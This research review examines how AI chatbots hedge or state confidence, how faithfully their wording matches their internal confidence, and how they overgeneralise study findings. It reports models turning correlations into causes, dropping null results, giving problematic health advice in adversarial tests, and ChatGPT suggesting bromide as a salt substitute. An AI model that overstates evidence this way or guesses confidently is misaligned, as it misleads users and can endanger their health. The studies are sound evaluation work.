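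*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) also examines appeals to authority. Wang asked American adults to evaluate claims about the climate with ChatGPT and measured, among other things, how far its responses drew on signs of authority. After allowing for differences between individuals, Wang found that these signs were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change. Judgments of credibility depended mostly on readers' own characteristics. Younger people, existing ChatGPT users and people who accepted the scientific consensus found the material more credible.

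These findings are correlational. Participants wrote their own prompts, and people with moderate views may ask for sources more often than people with strong views, so the attitudes could explain the authority cues rather than result from them. Less extreme views also aren't always more accurate. For example, readers who are rightly certain that people are warming the planet don't benefit from becoming less certain.

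### The case for percentages

The argument for putting a number in the answer can be set out like this:

1. Readers attach very different probabilities to the same word.
2. A number brings their readings closer together and closer to what the writer meant.
3. Better readings lead to better decisions.
4. Numbers don't cause enough harm of their own to cancel the benefit.
5. The system has a probability worth reporting.
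6. So it should report one when it answers an uncertain question.

The responses of Kent's colleagues and of the climate reports' readers leave little doubt that people interpret the same probability words differently. There is also good evidence that numbers helped readers of the climate reports, where each number clearly referred to a single event. The evidence is weaker for chatbots, because Warren and colleagues' interviewees couldn't agree on what the percentage measured. A developer can largely remove this problem by writing "there is about a 70% chance that magnesium helps you sleep" instead of putting "confidence: 70%" under four paragraphs of text.

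Reading a probability more accurately improves some decisions but not others. On the climate panel's scale, a landslide with a 5% chance and one with a 30% chance are both "unlikely". If being caught in a landslide is nine times as bad as leaving home for nothing, a family should leave whenever the probability is above 10%. They should therefore stay at 5% and leave at 30%, but they can't tell which to do from the word "unlikely". For someone merely curious about the year a bridge opened, "probably 1932" is enough. Warren and colleagues cite experiments from before language models in which numerical confidence improved people's performance and made their trust more appropriate. There is less direct evidence that it does so for ordinary chatbot questions.

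Opponents of numerical probabilities have raised three main objections. The oldest is that numbers imply more precision than the evidence supports. Kent divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", like himself, and "poets", one of whom accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because these suggest odds when there isn't enough evidence to state any. Kent called this fudging, and the poets invited him to try writing without it.

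A percentage can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Suppose a system has given 500 answers a probability of about 70%, and 350 were correct. Chance alone could have moved that result by 4 percentage points in either direction, so the result can't justify a claim to distinguish 70% from 73%. The system can avoid this false precision by rounding the number or giving a range, which Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer to a word when there is enough information. Replacing "about 70%" with "likely" doesn't change how precise the speaker's estimate is, but it hides the imprecision from the reader. A number doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so the answer should also mention, for example, that there have been only two small trials.

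The complaint is stronger when there is no sensible basis for any number. Kent's own rule for "possible" covers this case, as does the climate panel's practice of describing only the evidence and agreement when a subject is poorly understood. Supporters of numbers can reply that people who have to act will use some probability anyway, and that an informed guess is better than whatever they make up. This is convincing when a patient must choose a treatment today, but less so when a question can wait.

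In studies of climate reports, ordinary readers in many countries did better with a probability word and a number together than with the word alone, and people who ignore the number can still use the word. The most obvious objection to using numbers is that many people find percentages hard. Kent conceded that there were probably as many poets among his readers as among his writers, and that a carefully measured phrase might be lost on them. But readers who struggle with "90%" may not understand "very likely" either. The same risk can also feel different depending on how someone presents it. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and advise authors to consider giving both.

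Evidence is mixed on whether expressing uncertainty reduces trust. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, percentages got the lowest initial trust. Juanchich and colleagues describe earlier research in which admitting uncertainty made experts seem less competent, and other research in which it made people trust scientists more. In their own experiment, the forecast with a 10–33% range led readers to assume as much agreement among scientists as any of the wordings did. Hedges lowered people's trust in Kim and colleagues' study, but participants answered more questions correctly when they trusted the system less. Lower trust often benefits the user, though a company that wants people to like its chatbot may see it as a loss.

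According to a later CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 in which its analysts put percentages in two of its major series of reports. Percentages did not become the general rule, and the current American standard still requires analysts who describe a likelihood in words to choose from the official list. The list is a compromise between Kent's two camps, because analysts use the words in their reports and the manual defines those words with numbers. This works best for readers who have the manual, and chatbot users generally don't have one.

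On balance, the evidence favours giving a probability word and a rounded number together when a decision depends on the answer, and stating exactly what the number refers to. This assumes that the system's probabilities are reasonably accurate. If only 60% of the answers that a chatbot marks "85%" are correct, a reader who sees only "probably" and guesses 65% is closer to the truth than one who relies on the number.

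## Whether a model's words match its own confidence

A hedge or a percentage is useful only if it is related to how sure the model is. A chatbot may put "probably" in front of an answer it would give every time, then state as plain fact a date that would change if the user asked again. *Faithful calibration* is the match between how sure an answer sounds (its expressed confidence) and how sure the model is, judging by its behaviour (its intrinsic confidence). Unlike ordinary calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often answers are true, faithful calibration doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

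A model's wording can match its accuracy without matching its own confidence, or the reverse. A model that starts each of 100 answers with "I'm 60% sure" and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated. But it might give the same answer every time it is asked on 50 of those questions, and get them all right, while its answers to the other 50 keep changing and only 10 are right. The consistency of its answers separates the reliable ones from the unreliable ones, but a user who asks each question once can't tell them apart because they all carry the same hedge. A model might also give the same wrong birthday for a minor politician every time and state it without a hedge. Its wording then matches its confidence, but a reader who trusts it will be wrong.

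Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that it is more achievable to match a model's words to its own confidence than to the truth. They report that on factual questions, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one is typically between 70% and 85%. In their simulation of a model near the bottom of that range, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by refusing to answer some questions also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. If the model hedges instead, the user still gets those answers, and to hedge faithfully the model needs access only to its own uncertainty. Some researchers reply that models may contain a usable signal of truth that better methods could extract. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact.

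### How researchers measure it

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later studies have adapted. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and split its answer into separate claims.
2. Ask the same question 20 more times. The model's intrinsic confidence in a claim is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it.
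3. Have another language model rate how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The rating should match the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording.
4. Take the gap between decisiveness and confidence for each claim, average the gaps and subtract the result from 1.

For an answer with N claims, A₁ to A_N, the formula is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|

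*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but counts a new answer as half a contradiction if it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

Here is an example with an invented bridge. A model answers, "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932 and was probably designed by Ellen Marsh."

| Claim | Decisiveness | 20 new answers | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | 1.00 | 11 agree, 9 give another year | 0.55 | 0.45 |
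| Ellen Marsh designed it | 0.70 | 16 agree, 2 name someone else, 2 name nobody | 0.85 | 0.15 |

*MetaFaith* counts the two answers that name nobody as one contradiction, so confidence in the designer is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The average gap is 0.30, so the answer scores 0.70. It sounds much too sure of the year and a little too unsure of the designer, and both errors lower the score. The score does not depend on when the bridge actually opened.

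A model that never hedges can get a misleadingly high average on this score, because on easy questions it is usually as sure as it sounds. Researchers therefore group the answers by intrinsic confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, which Yona and colleagues use as a baseline.

But the grouped score has a weakness too. A model that made every answer sound 50% sure would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, although its hedges would give the reader no information. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges in the right places. It also matters whether the model's wording gets more decisive as its confidence rises.

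### What the tests found

The 2024 study tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. Given an ordinary request, none of them hedged, even when their answers varied, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the researchers asked them to hedge where appropriate, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things. Its score fell to 0.53 when the request included examples. The hedges were only weakly related to how consistent the answers were.

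Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open model families, and to 10 question sets on subjects from trivia to mathematics. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, they averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest. When the researchers used the best of several simple requests for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the request made little difference.

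Some of the lowest scores may reflect the measure more than the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on one dataset, which is hard to explain by tone alone. The measure needs answers at every level of confidence, so it becomes unstable when a model is nearly always sure. Later studies use a revised version that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

*MetaFaith* also found that established techniques for ordinary calibration do not reliably make models' wording more faithful. One technique, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering, cut GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness score on obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.21. Another, which gives more weight to the most relevant words when estimating confidence, cut it to 0.13. A simpler adjustment to the models' probabilities had mixed effects, and on science questions it raised one model's score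 from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Whether "likely" keeps one meaning

All these scores assume that the model uses words as people do. But a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is nearly certain, and a user could learn to read it that way if the habit were consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

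Researchers calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where each hedge appeared, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, the error grew from 0.11 to 0.26. The confidence behind a model's hedges tended to be higher on the sets where it got more answers right, so "likely" would tend to reflect more confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard one.

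Gemini 3.1 Pro looks steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so the predictions were easy and the choice of hedge was uninformative.

Most models did rank their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, largely because sentences with no hedge kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they choose. A developer converting hedges into probabilities would need a separate table for each model and kind of question.

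### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, are harder to test because each step depends on the ones before it and asking the question again produces different steps. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by restarting the model ten times from the same point in its reasoning and counting how often the continuation agreed with the original step. They also estimated confidence from token probabilities and from the model's internal states. They tested seven open models on hard questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and law.

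| Source of the confidence estimate | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Internal states | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Restarting the model | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Estimates of a model's confidence differed for the same text. Across models, the rank correlation between how decisive the reasoning sounded and the model's estimated confidence was 0.63 using token probabilities but only 0.10 using restarts. This is a problem for the idea of faithful calibration, because a model may not have a single level of confidence for its words to match. A claim that a model "expresses its uncertainty honestly" should specify how the researchers measured the uncertainty.

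Training on reasoning also made some models express less confidence than they had. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from internal states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness, which measures how well the wording matches the confidence, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The reasoning-trained version hesitated and corrected itself much more often in its text, but these expressions were not associated with lower confidence.

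It isn't clear how much this matters to users. "Wait, let me check that" may be part of working through a problem rather than an expression of doubt, and many people read only the final answer. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, so the effect of reasoning is still disputed.

### Other languages, and numbers instead of words

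Terranova and colleagues measured ordinary calibration, not faithful calibration, in English, French, German, Chinese, Italian, Japanese and Hindi. But they measured confidence in several ways, which shows where information gets lost between the model and its words. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers and then the models' hedges. The percentages that models wrote about their own answers were the worst calibrated.

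A developer who just tells a model to give readers a percentage may get a figure that is less accurate than the model's hedges. It would be better to calculate the number from repeated answers or token probabilities, where those are available, and to test it against questions with known answers.

Calibration was better in English than in the other six languages. Native speakers of Italian and Hindi perceived more confidence in the least certain phrases than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers perceived less in the most certain ones. These differences may partly reflect the particular people and phrases, since each language had only seven to ten usable annotators and GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases. Still, a developer can't assume that a hedge tested in English will work in translation.

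### Which current models have scores

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Using *MetaFaith*'s prompts and the revised measure, they scored GPT-5 at 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash at 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70. A model could score higher than all three, at 0.75 or above, by attaching the same moderate hedge to every answer.

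These models are no longer their makers' newest, and none of the studies of faithful calibration described here scored a Claude model. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better scores, since several models in *MetaFaith* were less faithful on the datasets where they were more accurate.

### Why training might make models sound sure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer every question, even if it has to guess, just as a student should on such an exam.

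Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If one responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second about 70, but the second also gives its users about 30 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model's score would drop to about 40. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

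"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows mathematically that grading is only part of the reason models make errors. Even a model trained on error-free text would make mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before anyone has graded it. The paper offers grading as an explanation for why the errors survive later training.

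A test that checks only whether the year is right rewards a guess over no answer, but it doesn't reward sounding sure. "I think it was 1932" gets the same point as "It was 1932". Such tests are therefore a better explanation for why models guess when they should decline to answer than for why they sound sure.

Another explanation is that people prefer confident answers. Developers train models partly on ratings of their output, often using a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which answers raters will like. If raters prefer confident answers, training will reward them. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models tended to give higher scores to high confidence. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite other work in which this training made models more overconfident than they were before. Training can make a model more overconfident without changing its tone, by making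 it give the same answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right.

However, models without this later training aren't more faithful. In *MetaFaith*, the untuned versions of two models scored 0.45 and 0.47, and the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.51 and 0.52. Terranova and colleagues found that such training consistently improved the calibration of the models' hedges and written percentages, but not of their internal confidence.

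Tulu 3 offers a closer test because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 after learning from example answers, 0.40 after learning from preferences between answers, and 0.38 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When the model was prompted to express uncertainty, its scores rose slightly at each stage, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. If preferences or right-or-wrong grading were the main reason for unfaithful wording, the scores should have fallen more clearly at those stages. But this is one small model, and its scores started so low that further damage might not show.

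It is also unclear how strongly people prefer confident answers. Human judges in *MetaFaith* chose answers with more faithful hedges 83% of the time, but the model had been told to express uncertainty in both versions, so the result doesn't show whether people prefer hedged answers to unhedged ones. Yona and colleagues suggest that hedging need not be a nuisance, since a model can hedge only the doubtful part of a long answer, such as a single date.

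A simpler explanation fits these results at least as well. Yona and colleagues (2026) note that models first learn from authoritative text that rarely expresses doubt, so their assured tone may come mostly from that text rather than from later training. Grading and ratings have given developers little reason to remove it.

### Better prompts

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They describe this as encouraging "metacognition", or awareness of one's own thinking. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with not asking the model to express uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking it to. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 0.57 with the simple request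 to 0.75 with the new prompts.

The part about self-awareness accounts for only some of the improvement. When the researchers removed it and kept the examples of hedging, GPT-4o-Mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69. The three other models they tested this way also kept at least about half of the improvement.

The prompts may not make models hedge in the right places. A model that always hedged by the same middling amount would score 0.75. Liu and Cohan tested four models and found that a prompt of this kind made each model's different hedges even harder to tell apart by confidence. In Gani and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, similar prompts improved accuracy but barely changed faithfulness.

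### Rewriting the answer

A developer can also leave the model alone and edit what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate how confident the model is in an answer, for example by generating 20 answers and seeing how many have the same meaning.
2. Correct the estimate using questions with known answers. If answers with an estimate of 90% are right only 70% of the time, 90% becomes 70%.
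3. Look up hedges that readers would take to mean about 70%.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with one of those hedges.

They tested the method on five open models. When they estimated confidence from the meanings of repeated answers, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. It still fell by 30% to 62% when they made the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another. The method also did better than asking the models to hedge.

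The researchers made these measurements with three small language models in place of human readers, although they checked the models against human ratings. Yeh and colleagues also report improvements of up to 66% in faithfulness, but they use the word differently. They measure how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, which compares the wording with the truth rather than with the model's confidence.

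This method can make an answer less faithful but more useful. If a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, a faithful answer has no hedge. But if such answers are right only three times in four, the reader is better off with "probably".

### Training models to report their confidence

Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest gains in faithful calibration. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence. Training rewards the model when these scores match how consistently it makes the same claims across repeated answers, and gives further rewards for being correct and well calibrated.

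The new element is that the model also predicts how many of its scores will match. For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training signal for faithfulness is multiplied by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts that 90% of its scores match but only 50% do, Z is 0.84 and the signal is multiplied by 1.84. A perfect prediction doubles the signal. Another language model then replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

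The researchers trained each model on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested it on ten datasets.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| With a *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With rewards for self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with numbers turned into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. On questions about obscure facts, the trained models were about equally faithful at every level of confidence. A model that used the same hedge everywhere could not achieve this, so the result is better evidence of real improvement than the average score.

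The size of the improvement is less certain. Llama's starting scores match, dataset by dataset, those that *MetaFaith* reported on the older measure for the same model with its best simple prompts, so they may have been taken from that paper. If they were, 0.60 and 0.84 are not strictly comparable, and the rise from 0.77 to 0.84 over ordinary reinforcement learning is the safer figure. Qwen's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was much larger, partly because the ordinary method did so badly. The largest models trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works as well on the much larger models that most people use.

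Yona and colleagues (2026) also warn that a model can learn to sound uncertain without tracking its own confidence, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. A model that did this would do well on a test full of obscure people but would fail to hedge on a familiar subject it was unsure about.

### Confidence that the evidence doesn't support

A model whose words match its confidence perfectly can still overstate the evidence. Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of advertisements for magnesium and answers 20 times out of 20 that magnesium prevents migraines. Its intrinsic confidence is 1, so a flat assertion gets a perfect score for faithfulness, even though the evidence might consist of two small trials.

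Repeated answers from one model can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. When a model is faithful, meaning its words match its own confidence, "I'm confident" means it would probably give the same answer again, but most users will take it to mean the answer is probably true.

Yona and colleagues (2026) call confident errors of this sort "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can correct them. A model could learn a person's birthday from existing records, but if nobody has properly tested a treatment, the knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet, and the best available answer is an uncertain one.

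Correcting a model's confidence against known answers, as Yeh and colleagues do, can catch overconfidence on trivia or exam questions. Unsettled scientific questions have no answer key, so a model's confidence on them is only as good as its reading of the studies, including how many there are, how large they were and what they measured.

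## How AI answers overstate what studies show

An answer can overstate a study without using any words that express confidence. For example, a paper might report that, among 120 adults with chronic back pain, a drug reduced pain by 8 points out of 100 more than a placebo did over 12 weeks. A chatbot may shorten this to "The drug reduces back pain", which claims far more than the trial found even though it contains no phrase like "certainly" or "experts agree".

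"The drug reduces back pain" is a *generic statement*, an unquantified generalisation in the present tense. It applies a result from 120 adults to people with back pain in general, including teenagers and pregnant women, whom such trials often leave out. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" also turns a result observed over 12 weeks into a lasting fact. Readers can't tell that the claim rests on one small trial, so they have no reason to expect that the next trial might disagree. The statement also omits the size of the reduction, 8 points, which some patients would barely notice.

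Generic statements are imprecise because they allow exceptions. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* gives the example "children like sweets", which could refer to some, most or all children. If 30% of patients get clear relief from a drug and 20% get it from a placebo, "the drug reduces pain" is defensible, but a reader might expect the drug to work for nearly everyone.

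Many general claims in the present tense are justified, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer," which is better than any past-tense version. But GRADE suggests using "reduces" without a qualifier only for high-certainty evidence, which a single trial of 120 people would rarely provide.

### Ten models summarise research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, some in early 2024 and the rest in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals and 100 full medical articles. Two specialists then checked whether the stated results in each text contained any of the following:

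- a generic statement
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act, such as "doctors should offer this treatment"

They coded a text as "generalised" if it contained at least one of these, then compared each summary with the original. They did not code whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so a summary that repeated an overgeneralisation from the original counted as faithful.

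Some of the changes were serious. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the dose, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. Another abstract reported that healthy habits were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had developed it during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o presented this correlation as cause and effect, writing that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

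Other changes were slight. In a summary of research on weight-loss surgery, DeepSeek kept the patient group and the comparison with no surgery, and mainly changed "was associated" to "is associated". The coding counts this the same as the change in the dulaglutide summary. The percentages below therefore show how often models broadened the wording of a claim, not how often they would have misled a doctor.

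Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one when the researchers made a plain request, told the model to work "step by step", or told it to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
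| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds. About 90% of the summaries contained one, compared with 20% of the abstracts. The share was therefore four or five times as high, which is still a very large difference.

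Newer models tended to do worse, but the trend wasn't uniform. ChatGPT-4.5, the latest OpenAI model in the test, gave 41 generalised summaries when given the plain request, fewer than ChatGPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest the trend may come from training that rewards confident, broadly useful answers, but they did not test this.

Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and none of the three versions differed from them statistically significantly. This is good evidence of faithfulness for Claude 2, which had 19 generalised summaries, but much weaker evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of that model's 100 summaries, 40 had a generalised conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

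People overgeneralise too, so the researchers also compared the models with human writers. For the 100 full articles, they used summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarise new research for doctors. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. For example, if 30 of 100 human summaries contained one, odds five times as high would mean that about 68 of 100 model summaries did.

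Journal Watch is a demanding comparison because experts write it for other experts. A university press office trying to attract attention might overstate findings at least as much as a chatbot does. But many people use a chatbot instead of reading the paper, so its answers should be compared with careful summaries.

### Why asking for accuracy made it worse

The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.1 to 3.3, so the average effect could be small. But DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24.

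Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to. They present the comparison as a guess, and there is little reason to expect a language model to do the same. A model might also not count "reduces" as an inaccuracy, since the sentence is about the right drug and disease. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

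The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, was 0 rather than 0.7. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable token. People who use a chatbot's ordinary website usually can't change the temperature.

The researchers also suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would suit a summary of one trial, but using the past tense for everything would produce sentences such as "smoking caused lung cancer", which sounds as if it no longer does. A sensible compromise would be to use the past tense for single studies and the present tense for conclusions that many good studies support.

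Adding a hedge doesn't correct an overly broad claim. Many of the broadened claims were already hedged, such as LLaMA 3.3's statement that a study "suggests" one blood thinner is more effective than aspirin. Readers can infer from "suggests" that the finding is uncertain, but not which patients the researchers studied or for how long.

### How people and models interpret generics

A broad sentence would do little harm if readers understood it as a narrower claim. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do this. They studied 192 people who had at most a bachelor's degree and 240 with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate runs each.

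Every participant rated 18 research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, depending on the version of the survey. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people in the study to all people, and how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

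| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A psychologist who writes "asking more questions increases liking" may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand. The difference is one of degree, about a third of a point out of five. If the models erred, they erred in the other direction. Good evidence from many trials supports the sentence about statins, so a model is right to rate it as highly credible. That defence is less convincing for a conclusion about the mindsets of musicians and actors.

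Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a result applied by 0.36 points and raised its credibility slightly, by 0.05. This is somewhat reassuring for scientists who worry that careful wording will make them less believable, although hedged versions lost 0.14 points of credibility.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 selected the second wording 52% of the time. One of its replies included the argument that hedging and attribution "can dilute the message" for readers who aren't experts. Some cautious wordings can be unclear. One participant objected that "was effective" could sound as if the treatment had stopped working, and others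 found "might" too vague to be worth saying. But "this study suggests" is easy to understand, and DeepSeek selected it in 56% of its runs.

Fifty runs of one model show how that model tends to respond, and aren't comparable to the opinions of 50 people. Choosing a sentence in a survey is a different task from summarising a paper. ChatGPT-5's preference for generics still suggests that the tendency persisted beyond the models of early 2025. Neither experiment covers the models that people use in late 2026, so the percentages for summaries shouldn't be applied to them.

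### Fifty health questions designed to invite mistakes

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't give it a paper to summarise. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The results appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026.

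Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer "problematic" if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and about 20% highly so. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A request for a list of treatments gives a chatbot more chances to include a bad one than a question with a single correct answer.

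CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two-thirds in the other three subjects. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain and added few caveats. Their references were poor, with a median completeness score of 40%.

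The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial wording may have made problematic answers look more common than they are, so the 50% figure is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. The "problematic" label also covers several different faults, including missing information and "false balance", in which a chatbot gives scientific and unscientific claims similar weight. False balance casts too much doubt on the science while overstating the evidence for the unscientific claim. So the test can't show how often the chatbots made a weak finding sound strong.

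All five chatbots ran on models that are now several generations old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test of newer chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer was potentially harmful. This is encouraging, but each chatbot gave only 11 answers. A chatbot that makes a mistake in one of every five answers on average would still make none in 11 answers about 9% of the time.

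Newer chatbots can also mislead by omission. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and was hospitalized with hallucinations. That claim is a generic that holds for some chemical uses but is dangerous as advice about food. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None of them repeated the mistake, and Illingworth thought the answers were good but left out important things.

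### Asking the same questions for ten weeks

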